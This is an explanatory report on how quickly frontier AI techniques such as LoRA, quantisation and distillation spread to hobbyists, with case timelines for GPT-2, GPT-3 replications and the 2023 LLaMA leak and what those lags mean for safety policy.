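# How fast frontier AI techniques reach hobbyists: case timelines and what they mean for safety

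## What spreads, to whom, and how the time is counted

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date. A few companies build them, and most sell access to a model without releasing the model itself. Other people get the same abilities when rival laboratories train comparable models and give them away, volunteers shrink those models to run on home computers, and enthusiasts retrain them for purposes the original developer never planned or had forbidden. Researchers call this spread diffusion, and the time between two dated steps in it is a diffusion lag.

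The lag matters for safety because a company that controls a new ability can watch how customers use it, refuse some requests and close accounts. Once a comparable model is free to download, nobody can do that for every copy. The lag, or safety window, gives other people time to prepare, for instance by repairing software before attackers have the same tools to break it. In the best-known cases since 2019, reported lags run from a few hours to about two years. They vary partly because the techniques differ and partly because people choose different events as the start and end of the lag.

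### Weights, and three ways to work on them

A language model or an image generator is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the model's output fits the training data. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Someone with a copy of the weights, a computer with enough memory, and common software can run the model without the developer's help.

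The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so customers use the model by sending requests to the developer's service. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) distinguishes the two by oversight, because all use of a closed model passes through its developer, while people can run and modify an open-weight model unmonitored on their own devices.

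Open-weight is a weaker condition than open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source, argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that people need the data and code as well as the weights to study and modify a system properly. Few developers go that far, though Ai2 (2026), an American non-profit laboratory, publishes its training data. The distinction makes little difference to a hobbyist who only wants to run or alter a model, since the weights are enough, but it matters more to someone who hopes to build a new model from scratch.

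Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small, chosen dataset. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a user who trains an image model on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that anyone who holds a model's weights can often use fine-tuning to undo the safeguards its developer trained in.

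Fine-tuning all of a large model's weights takes far more memory than running the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that fine-tuning GPT-3 this way took 1.2 terabytes. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, wanted to use less memory. Their method, low-rank adaptation, is based on a guess that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself.

The saving is easiest to see on a single piece of GPT-3. A model keeps its weights in large rectangular tables, or matrices, and one of GPT-3's has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, which makes about 151 million numbers. LoRA freezes this matrix, W₀, and learns a correction to it:

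W = W₀ + BA

Here B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. The user chooses the rank, which is the number of columns in B and rows in A. At rank 4, B has 12,288 rows and 4 columns, and A has 4 rows and 12,288 columns. Together they hold 98,304 numbers, or 0.065% of the original 151 million. B starts as all zeros, so the correction is zero and the model is unchanged when training begins. Training then changes only A and B.

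Hu and colleagues did this for two of the matrices in each layer of GPT-3, which shrank the file saved for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. In their tests, quality matched or exceeded that of full fine-tuning. The add-on does nothing without the base model, but people who already have the base model can easily trade add-ons. Individuals can also make their own. For image models, Hawkins and colleagues found that as few as 20 pictures, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and about 15 minutes were enough.

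Quantisation deals with the other obstacle, the memory needed just to run a model. It stores each weight at lower precision, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. The programmer Georgi Gerganov made this practical for language models in March 2023 with llama.cpp, a free program whose stated goal was to run a 4-bit model on a MacBook. *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* (Willison, 2026) quotes his notes, which describe the program as "hacked in an evening".

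Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so a paying customer of a closed service can attempt it. One community model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, is named Qwen3.6-27B-Claude-Opus-Reasoning-Distill-v2-GGUF. Qwen3.6-27B is the base model, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. Claude Opus is the closed Anthropic model that supplied the training examples, and GGUF is a file format for running models locally with llama.cpp. The name is the uploader's own description and is not evidence of how much of Claude's ability the new model gained.

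### What can pass from one group to another

Five different things can spread, and they leave the recipient with very different amounts of work:

- An idea in a paper. The recipient still needs engineers, data and a great deal of computing power.
- Code, which saves engineering time. For a technique that consists mostly of software around a model, code may be the whole of it.
- Data, which a competitor can train on directly.
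- Weights. The expensive part is over, and the recipient only has to run the model.
- Access to a service. The customer gets answers and the developer can cut the customer off, which is the basis of structured access, the policy of offering a model only through a controlled service or to vetted users.

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Ben Cottier, Rethink Priorities, 2022) gives the usual account of how AI techniques spread. It studies nine language models similar to GPT-3 and distinguishes four mechanisms of diffusion.

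- Open publication: the original developers make the thing public, or allow someone else to.
- Replication: someone trains a new model from scratch with the same architecture, and its scores on the same tests come within 2% of the original's. This is a strict definition. People often use the word for any new model or code that someone builds to match a published result without having the original.
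- Incremental research: someone makes a fairly small change to a known method and ends up with something as good or better.
- Multiple discovery: two groups arrive at the same result independently.

In multiple discovery nothing passes between the groups, but it belongs on the list because it affects how much time secrecy can gain. If a rival was about to find the same thing anyway, withholding the paper would have gained very little.

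The mechanisms also reinforce one another. Datasets, smaller models, software tools and details of method spread piece by piece, each harmless enough on its own, until the large model is much easier to build. Rethink Priorities calls this a "diffusion cascade". A developer can therefore speed up its imitators even while keeping its weights private.

Leaks and distillation have since become important routes too. Cottier left out leaks and espionage because neither seemed to have played a part up to then, but within months the weights of Meta's LLaMA model were circulating without permission. In a leak, unlike in open publication, the developer chooses neither the date nor the version. Distillation makes the distinction between service access, the safest of the five items, and weights, the least recoverable, less clear, because someone with only access to a service can use it to produce new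 weights with some of the same ability.

### Who the hobbyists are

Hobbyists are people outside firms and funded laboratories who run, adapt and share models, mostly on rented or home hardware. Many of them use the website Hugging Face, which reached 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, according to the company that runs it (Hugging Face, 2026). People who make images also use Civitai, a site where LoRA add-ons are commonly shared.

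*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) has the best figures on who contributes, based on 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Models from unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% of downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while companies' share fell from about 70% to 37%. These figures don't show who downloads the models, and an unaffiliated account may well belong to a professional working in their spare time. Still, amateurs and near-amateurs clearly supply a large part of what others run.

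Most hobbyists convert, shrink and adapt models that laboratories release rather than train their own from scratch. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups specialising in repackaging accounted for more than 22% of downloads in the latest year. Repackaging can be quick. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face records show that a user called bartowski created a page for a converted copy at 02:24 UTC the next morning. A 4-bit copy of a smaller, distilled version followed about three hours later. According to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research, 151,448 models have been derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026.

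The average model downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion weights, but the median had only 406 million, so a minority with strong hardware pulls the average up. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that millions of people run near-frontier models at home. Automated systems that repeatedly fetch small models also distort the numbers, and Longpre and colleagues call downloads a proxy for use at best.

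### Six stages

Six dated events mark a technique's way from a laboratory to the public.

1. First demonstration. A developer shows in public that a system can do something new, through a product, a demonstration or test results. The ability itself may be older, because laboratories sometimes hold back finished work: Rethink Priorities estimates a delay of four months for the GPT-3 paper.
2. Public description. Someone publishes enough about the method for outsiders to attempt it. This can happen on the day of the demonstration, or never.
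3. Open equivalent. Anyone may download weights (or code, if the technique is a piece of software) that match the first system on some stated measure.
4. Running on home hardware. Someone runs an equivalent on a single machine that a private person might own. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that one top gaming card costing under $2,500 can run models that match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, though it warns that small models are more often tuned to the tests and that the practical lag may be longer.
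5. Community adaptation. People outside firms publish altered versions, add-ons or tools.
6. Documented misuse. A court, a police force, a company or a researcher records an actual harmful use.

The order can vary. Criminals may misuse a closed service long before an open equivalent exists, and volunteers may publish a shrunken copy that is still too big for a home computer, as with the full version of R1. The sixth date is the least reliable because it gives only the latest time by which misuse had begun. Private copies leave no logs to inspect, so the first misuse may have come much earlier.

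### Why "the lag" needs two end points

Suppose a company builds a program that can copy a person's voice from ten seconds of speech. Everything in this timeline is invented.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January | The company demonstrates the program |
| 10 April | It publishes a paper on the method |
| 10 November | Another laboratory releases weights that do equally well on a listening test |
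| 24 November | A volunteer's 4-bit copy runs on a gaming PC |
| 26 November | Someone shares an add-on for one actor's voice |
| 10 March, next year | Police describe a fraud that used the program |

The length of the lag depends on which events mark its start and end. Voice copying ran on home hardware 14 days after the open equivalent appeared. The open equivalent came seven months after the paper and ten months after the first demonstration. Documented misuse came 14 months after the demonstration. A newspaper could report any of these figures as the time voice copying took to "get out", and readers would conclude that the company had either two weeks to prepare or more than a year.

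All four are lags between events. They follow one technique, and once the dates are known they stay put. Much of the research on open models measures something else, a lag in matched capability, which takes a new open model's score on some test and looks back to see when a closed model first did as well. The analyst yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes it as

gap = D − T

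where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model reached the same score or a higher one. The two kinds of lag can come apart. If the downloadable voice program had done worse on the listening test than the original, it would still have been the first open program of its kind, ten months after the demonstration. In matched capability it would have been level with some older and weaker closed program, or with none.

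A matched-capability lag also depends on the test. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind on the general index that yaroslavvb used. AISI tested the same model on short hacking tasks and found it level with closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the model got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations.

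These numbers also don't show how long open models will take to reach today's frontier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but by the time GLM-5.2 came out, the best closed model scored 60. The 3.4 months is how far behind closed models open models were in reaching 51. The time they will need to get from 51 to 60 can only be forecast, and it could be shorter or much longer than that.

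## GPT-2 and GPT-3: six months and two years to an open copy

In mid-February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. It could turn a few opening lines into several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI published a paper about the method and a small version with 124 million weights. It withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse.

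Academics mostly took this badly. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) reported on 15 February that many language researchers thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of wanting publicity.

OpenAI's own staff had doubts too. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on interviews with 37 people, some of them at OpenAI. A senior member of the laboratory told him that colleagues had wondered whether "deep fakes for text" were worth worrying about, and that most people were confused by the question. The staff also wanted to show that a laboratory could break the habit of publishing everything, before more dangerous models came along.

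### The release, month by month

| Date (2019) | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-February | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and releases the version with 124 million weights |
| May | OpenAI releases 355 million weights, and samples of text from all four sizes |
| June | A student in Munich announces a copy of the full model, then decides not to publish it |
| 20 August | OpenAI releases 774 million weights |
| 22 August | Two students at Brown University publish OpenGPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights |
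| September | The software company Salesforce publishes CTRL, with 1.6 billion weights |
| 5 November | OpenAI releases the full GPT-2 |

At first OpenAI didn't promise to release anything more. In May it began to call its policy staged release, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains the reasoning. Larger models write coherent text more reliably, so they are probably easier to misuse. If a laboratory releases the small models first and watches what people do with them, it will have some evidence when it decides whether to release the large ones.

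Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied the larger versions under legal agreements with OpenAI. The Stanford survey *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the policy as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models.

OpenAI did not expect to be the only one with such a model for long. It acknowledged in February that some researchers could already reproduce its results, but hoped that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first.

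### How two students copied GPT-2

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen were master's students at Brown who had never worked on language models. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they and their colleagues copied GPT-2. Most of the work was finding substitutes for what OpenAI had withheld.

The students started with the code for Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to study machine-written fake news. Grover's developers had held back their largest model but published the training code. The students changed that code to match GPT-2's training task and kept nearly all of its settings.

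They built their dataset using the method in OpenAI's paper, which drew on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They collected the links from a public archive of Reddit posts and removed Wikipedia, because several of the standard tests draw on it. Then they extracted the English text and deleted near-duplicates and very short documents. They also published the dataset, so others replicating the model could skip this work.

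Google supplied the computing power through a programme that gave researchers free time on its own AI chips. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted published work that showed off those chips, since for a while GPT-2 was much easier to train on them than on Nvidia's. Google also asked the students to release the model quietly.

Three different prices for OpenGPT-2 are in circulation, and all three are defensible:

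- About $50,000 is the students' estimate of what one training run would cost at cloud prices.
- About $500,000 is the value of everything they used. They trained ten models with slightly different methods, and the first turned out to be the best.
- Under $10,000 is Gokaslan's guess at what a patient imitator would pay, with a single run that took more than a month.

The usual measure of how close a copy comes is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely candidates a model is left with when it predicts the next word, so lower is better. According to Shevlane, on most test texts OpenGPT-2 scored slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the version with 774 million weights. So from 22 August anyone could download a model very close to the one OpenAI was still withholding. Two days earlier OpenAI had written, correctly, that nobody had yet publicly released a model of that size.

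### The copies that stayed private

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tried before the students at Brown did. In early June he announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone talked him out of it. The discussion post *the hacker learns to trust* quotes him as saying he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google supplied the rest, which he valued at around $43,000. He had nearly given up for lack of computer memory when Google emailed to ask how he liked the hardware. He mentioned GPT-2 in his reply, and Google offered him a much bigger machine.

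OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, and two of the researchers behind GPT-2 spent an hour on a call with Leahy. They told him more about how propagandists might use the model, but he still leaned toward publishing. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, changed Leahy's mind with a different argument. Shlegeris thought that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that somebody would one day build a dangerous model, and by then researchers should be used to giving each other time to check. Leahy didn't want to be known as the first person to break that norm, and six days after his announcement he said he would keep the model to himself.

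The model turned out to be poor. Leahy's *Addendum* gives its perplexity on three standard tests as 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29, where GPT-2 had scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51. He thought it was probably no more dangerous than the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had already released. One commenter on the discussion post called withholding such a model purely symbolic, and Leahy agreed that it was a symbolic act. He had at least as much hardware as OpenAI, and code that followed the paper as closely as he could manage, but he still went wrong in details that nobody had published. He believed the faults were easy to fix, and one of Grover's developers told Shevlane that with another month and more data, Leahy would have come a lot closer.

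Several better-equipped groups had working copies and said little about them. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Hugging Face, then a small chatbot company, trained its own version and said it would not release a bigger model before OpenAI did. Nvidia trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion weights, more than five times GPT-2's size, and published the code but not the weights.

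Shevlane thinks companies found it easier to withhold their models because they already review papers before publication and employ lawyers and press officers who worry about scandal. The two students who released the first open copy had no such staff. The six months between GPT-2's announcement and that release are a poor measure of how long the model took to build, because other people had built it earlier and the wait lasted until someone with a good copy wanted to share it.

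OpenAI said in November that it was simply completing its plan so that the field would have one full example of a staged release. The senior member Shevlane interviewed admitted that the number of similar models in circulation had also influenced the decision.

### What OpenAI learned about misuse

OpenAI watched forums and websites where people had organised disinformation or harassment before. It sorted possible abusers by skill, from curious amateurs to programmers who could build a spam tool to professional teams employed by governments. Solaiman and colleagues report that some forum users discussed misusing GPT-2 soon after the announcement, apparently because of the press coverage, and that the talk had died down by mid-May. Those users understood little about the technology. By November OpenAI had seen people discuss spam and phishing but had found no code or documentation for carrying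 them out.

This is good evidence about amateurs but very weak evidence about governments, whose work would not show up on a public forum. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this limit and mention that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

The partners' studies showed how GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned it separately on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and each version produced propaganda that fitted its ideology. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found news stories written by GPT-2. OpenAI reported in November that the full model's stories scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version with 774 million weights and 6.07 for the one with 355 million. The small difference between the two largest versions made OpenAI more willing to release the full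 model.

The delay probably didn't prevent much harm. OpenGPT-2 was free to download for eleven weeks before the official release, and OpenAI still found no strong evidence of misuse in that time. The quality of the model's writing is a more likely explanation, since Solaiman and colleagues note that it was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages out of the model unless a person checked them.

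The nine months did produce research: the credibility surveys, the Middlebury experiments and several studies of detection. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), substantial research on social effects generally takes many weeks or months and sometimes years, so nine months is within the useful range, though towards the short end.

Clark has since expressed some regret about how confident the decision was. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him as saying that people who worry about AI tend to be right that something will happen but have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how badly. Willison adds that by the time Clark wrote this, training a GPT-2-class model from scratch cost about $20.

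### Cohen's objection: withholding hampers the defence

In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. He said large language models were the best tools available for detecting text that the same models had written. If he is right, withholding the model deprives researchers who can't afford to build their own of a detector, without stopping an attacker with some money from building a generator.

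Grover's developers had evidence for this, as their largest model recognised text from Grover models with 92% accuracy. One of them told Shevlane that the biggest danger was in not releasing such models, because attackers would eventually build better ones and nobody would have studied how to defend against them.

OpenAI tested the claim that a text generator is the best detector of its own output, and found that it wasn't. Solaiman and colleagues built a detector from RoBERTa, a language model that cannot readily write text but is good at classifying it. With 356 million weights, it recognised the full GPT-2's output about 95% of the time, and it did better than a GPT-2 model of equal capacity that they had fine-tuned for the same job. They also noted that releasing a model gives it to attackers too, and that no detector is foolproof.

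Their results partly support Cohen, though. A detector trained only on text from small models did worse on text from large ones, so defenders did need output from the full GPT-2. OpenAI had provided this in May by publishing samples, which is much safer than publishing weights. But samples from the standard model don't show what it would write after an attacker fine-tuned it. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a detector meant for the original fell to 76%. Outside researchers could only study such cases properly by fine-tuning the model themselves. To do that with the full version, they had to be one of OpenAI's four partners or wait for OpenGPT-2.

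Even the better detectors weren't much use by themselves, which further weakens the objection. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose GPT-2 writes 10,000 of the million posts on a website, and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post. It catches 9,500 of the fakes but also flags 49,500 posts by real people, so more than four in five of its alarms are false. OpenAI concluded that websites would have to rely on other signs, such as how fast an account posts and which accounts share an internet address. Platforms could work on those without a model's weights. For GPT-2, then, Cohen was right that secrecy got in researchers' way, but the detectors they were trying to build would have been a weak defence.

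### GPT-3: 23 months, with an asterisk

OpenAI published the paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. This time OpenAI kept the weights private and let customers use the model through its own service, where it could monitor their use. By March 2021 the service was producing 4.5 billion words a day.

Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta had explicitly set out to reproduce GPT-3, and OPT-175B has the same number of weights. Its accuracy was about 2% lower on average across the 14 tests used for both models, which only just qualifies it as a replication under Rethink Priorities' definition.

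However, OPT-175B was less open than OpenGPT-2, because researchers had to apply for the weights. Ben Cottier, who wrote the Rethink Priorities study, estimates that hundreds to thousands of them could have got approval. The first model of this class that anyone could download was BLOOM, which was available by July 2022, about 26 months after the GPT-3 paper. BigScience, a large collaboration organised by Hugging Face, built it using a supercomputer that French state agencies provided. Cottier regards BLOOM as similar to GPT-3 but not as a copy. In November 2022 he was still 90% confident that no model indisputably better than GPT-3 was free to download.

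These models were impractical to run at home, since the weights alone fill 350 gigabytes. Cottier calculates that running BLOOM on rented machines for a day would produce 150 million words for $240, while OpenAI would have charged about $4,000 for the same quantity from GPT-3. But he thinks the person doing this would need to be an excellent computer science graduate with three months to spare.

### What Cottier found in nine models

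Cottier compared GPT-3 with eight similar models, using published papers, his own estimates, and interviews or emails with about 30 experts. Seven of the nine meet his definition of a GPT-3-like model, which predicts text, uses all of its weights for every word, and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. He included the other two, which are weaker, because they were interesting for other reasons. He acknowledges that much of his data is uncertain, with the top of a range often ten times the bottom. He was 90% confident in the ranges given below.

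| | OpenGPT-2 | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | August 2019 | May 2020 | May 2022 |
| Weights | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| Computing for the final training run | about $50,000 | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, with trials and failures | about $500,000 | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
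| Core team | 2 students | 25 people | 11 people |
| Public access to the weights | open to anyone | none | researchers, on application |

Meta's final training run cost about a seventh of OpenAI's. Cottier attributes part of this to better chips, since Meta's Nvidia A100s can be up to six times as efficient as the older V100s used for GPT-3. Meta's engineers also had two more years of published advice and free software to draw on.

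A further saving arrived too late for Meta to use. The computing that a model of this type needs for training is approximately

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which makes about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. In March 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. By their formula, a model with 15 billion weights and 1.17 trillion tokens should do as well as GPT-3, for about 1.05 × 10²³ operations, a third of the original bill. The smaller size matters even more to hobbyists. At 4 bits per weight, 15 billion weights take up 7.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card.

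#### What slowed the copies down

The biggest obstacle was computing power, followed by expertise. In a typical project, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries and about 31 times as much as gathering the raw training data. Money and expertise can partly substitute for each other. Cottier estimates that with $2 million for computing, only the best three to seven laboratories in the world could have reproduced GPT-3, because they would have had almost no room for failed runs. With $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it. He was 85% confident that in the two years after the GPT-3 paper, every publicly known model of this class came from an AI company with more than $10 million or from a partnership that included one.

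Google and DeepMind already had the money and the people, but in Shevlane's view they didn't know that models like GPT-3 were so useful or that making them larger would improve them so predictably. Some researchers told him that the GPT-3 paper was riskier than the weights because it revealed this. OpenAI's staff had worried about the same thing and held the paper back for some months.

#### What sped them up

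Cottier ranks publicity first. Much of the excitement began only when users of OpenAI's service started showing on Twitter what GPT-3 could do. OpenAI had not published the weights and could cut off any customer's access, but its customers' posts still showed rivals that such a model was worth building.

Free computing power from sponsors comes second in his ranking, and free software for training large models third. One such tool, Megatron-LM, grew out of the code that Nvidia published in August 2019 for its oversized version of GPT-2. The teams behind OPT-175B and BLOOM both used it. Cottier's diffusion cascade is made up of such pieces, and he tries to put numbers on some of them, mostly from the experience of EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who set out to build an open GPT-3:

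- OpenAI had published GPT-3's training settings. EleutherAI copied them instead of searching for its own, which saved about a month.
- Good training code was not yet public when EleutherAI began, and writing it took about two months. Meta, with more engineers, lost perhaps two weeks for the same reason.
- A shortage of ready-made training data, and of code to prepare it, cost EleutherAI about four weeks.

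These are guesses with wide ranges (zero to three months for the training settings, for example), but they suggest that withholding code delays volunteers far longer than it delays a large company.

#### Delayed papers

Cottier thinks that keeping a model's existence secret probably also slowed other developers significantly in two cases, though he did not work out by how much. OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months, and DeepMind waited about nine months to publish its paper on Gopher, a model that it had finished in December 2020 and that outperformed GPT-3. Longer secrecy would have had a limited benefit, because he would have expected someone else to find the same results in about six months, with a range of one to 18 months, if OpenAI had published nothing.

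### How far the volunteers got

EleutherAI released its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, in February 2022. It has 20 billion weights and performs worse than GPT-3. The group had begun on Google's free programme, which had been enough for GPT-2 but could not support a model of GPT-3's size. CoreWeave, a young cloud computing firm, then lent its hardware for free because it wanted someone to test the machines and find out what customers would need.

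Cottier counts this as a failed replication attempt. In EleutherAI's view, the group stopped at 20 billion weights partly by choice. Sid Black, who did more of the work than anyone, told Cottier that the team would probably have reproduced GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more chips, and later put the chance at roughly 40 to 50%.

The arithmetic partly supports the volunteers. Training GPT-NeoX-20B took about 9.3 × 10²² operations, nearly 90% of the amount needed to match GPT-3 under DeepMind's formula. EleutherAI had almost enough computing power but, like everyone else at the time, didn't yet know how best to divide it between model size and amount of text. DeepMind published the formula a month after GPT-NeoX-20B's release.

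### Why GPT-3 took nearly four times as long

Building a rival to GPT-3 did not take much longer than building one to GPT-2. DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after the GPT-3 paper, about as long as the students at Brown took to publish OpenGPT-2. Meta gave outsiders access to the weights of a comparable model 17 months after Gopher was finished. In the meantime, by Cottier's count, developers finished at least nine models of this class, and none of them made the weights widely available.

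Meta's OPT-175B project lasted only about 78 days, so for most of the 23 months before an open copy appeared, nobody who was able to copy GPT-3 was willing to release the copy.

Price seems to explain why so few people were both able and willing to release a copy. In 2019 even students could train one, because a run worth $50,000 was small enough for Google to give away as advertising. Meta's final run cost about 34 times that, even after two years of cheaper hardware, and the total bill was $6 million, which only companies and governments could afford. Companies generally kept the weights because they wanted to sell access to their models or avoid bad press. The first to release theirs were Meta, which wanted researchers to be able to study such a model, and a public collaboration with a state supercomputer.

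OpenAI's choices about release also made some difference. The staged release of GPT-2 gave imitators parts they could use. Leahy thought the code OpenAI had published was about 80% of what he needed, and the students at Brown used the tokenizer released with the small models. With GPT-3, imitators got only the paper and the service. But this difference can't have mattered much to a company as large as Meta if, as Cottier estimates, missing code delayed Meta by only two weeks.

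Two cases are too few to separate these causes with confidence, and the 23-month figure for GPT-3 slightly understates the lag. Measured to the date when anyone could download the weights, it is 26 months. Shevlane reached a similar view from the interviews before OPT-175B existed: GPT-2 was large enough that students needed a sponsor to replicate it but small enough that they could find one, whereas few groups in the world could afford to replicate GPT-3.

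### How Cottier's expectations turned out

Cottier finished writing in late 2022, just before language models became mass-market products. He was 70% confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more secretive about their language models, and 65% confident that Google would release fewer of its best ones. Both predictions came true, and all of these developers now keep the weights of their strongest models private.

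Cottier also expected models of roughly GPT-3's ability to spread faster from then on, and they did. Months later, the leak of Meta's LLaMA put much smaller and more efficient models on people's own computers. He had left leaks out of his analysis but listed them among the questions to investigate.

Cottier's belief that computing power would remain the main barrier has partly held up, since well-funded companies still train the strong open models and hobbyists adapt them. But he also thought that future frontier models would be at least as hard to replicate as GPT-3, and anyone who took this to mean lags of two years or more would have overestimated them. By mid-2026 GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind the closed models on one general index, and later measurements also mostly put the gap at months. Cottier had forecast growing secrecy at the three leading developers, but the open weights came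 from other companies, which could afford the training and had decided that giving a model away was good for business.

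## LLaMA: a leak and the ten days after it

By the summer of 2022 anyone could download BLOOM, a model of roughly GPT-3's size and ability, but almost nobody could run it at home. That changed after 2 March 2023, when someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta had meant for approved researchers. By 13 March volunteers had run the smallest version on a laptop, a Raspberry Pi and a phone, and a team at Stanford had spent less than $600 training it to follow instructions.

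| Date (2023) | Days after the leak | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | −6 | Meta announces LLaMA and invites researchers to apply |
| 2 March | 0 | A user of the message board 4chan posts a torrent of the weights |
| 6 March | 4 | Meta asks Hugging Face to remove copies |
| 10 March | 8 | Georgi Gerganov releases llama.cpp |
| 12 March | 10 | LLaMA runs on a Raspberry Pi |
| 13 March | 11 | LLaMA runs on a Pixel 6 phone; Stanford announces Alpaca |
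| 16 March | 14 | The company Replicate explains how to train a copy of Alpaca |
| 21 March | 19 | GitHub acts on a copyright notice from Meta |
| 18 July | 138 | Meta releases Llama 2 for anyone to download |

### Six days of restricted access

LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion, but Meta trained its smaller models on far more text. The smallest was trained on a trillion tokens, about 150 per weight, compared with fewer than two per weight for GPT-3. At six operations per weight per token, training the largest LLaMA took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, 1.7 times as many as GPT-3. Hobbyists could not have paid for that, but the trained models took little computing power to run, and Meta reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3 on most tests.

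Meta let anyone have the code for running the models but made people apply for the weights. It said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it would decide case by case on requests from researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. The licence barred commercial use, and Meta said these limits were partly to prevent misuse.

Accounts of the leak differ by a day. The Verge, as quoted in Future Timeline's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023), dates the torrent to 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts the post at about 9:45 on Thursday evening, Indian time, which is 16:15 UTC on 2 March. The earlier date must be right, because by 23:05 UTC that day somebody had mockingly proposed adding the torrent to LLaMA's own GitHub page to save Meta bandwidth. That was just past midnight on 3 March in much of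 Europe, which may explain the later date.

The weights had been outside Meta for much less than six days when the torrent appeared. On 1 March an applicant was still asking on the GitHub page whether anyone had been approved. At about 04:00 UTC the next morning, people there began to describe trouble running the files they had downloaded, and the torrent followed roughly 12 hours later. OpenAI had shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with four institutions under legal agreements, while Meta was sending LLaMA to a long list of individual applicants, any one of whom could make the weights public.

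According to Analytics India Magazine, the leaker carelessly left a personal identifier in the files. A programmer then published a script called llama-dl, which downloaded the weights quickly through the leaker's download link. Meta disabled the link within hours, and the programmer changed the script to use a copy he had made.

### How 7 billion weights fit on a laptop

The smallest model at first needed close to 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than any ordinary gaming card had. Analytics India Magazine reports that over the weekend of 4 and 5 March, people used an existing compression library to fit it on an RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card. Someone else ran it on a desktop computer's main processor at several words a second. So LLaMA reached home hardware about three days after the leak and five days before the release of llama.cpp on 10 March. llama.cpp made the model more convenient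 to run, since it needed no graphics card and worked on an ordinary MacBook.

Quantisation made the model smaller by storing each weight in fewer bits. The "7-billion" model has 6.74 billion weights, which take up 13.48 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 3.37 gigabytes at 4 bits.

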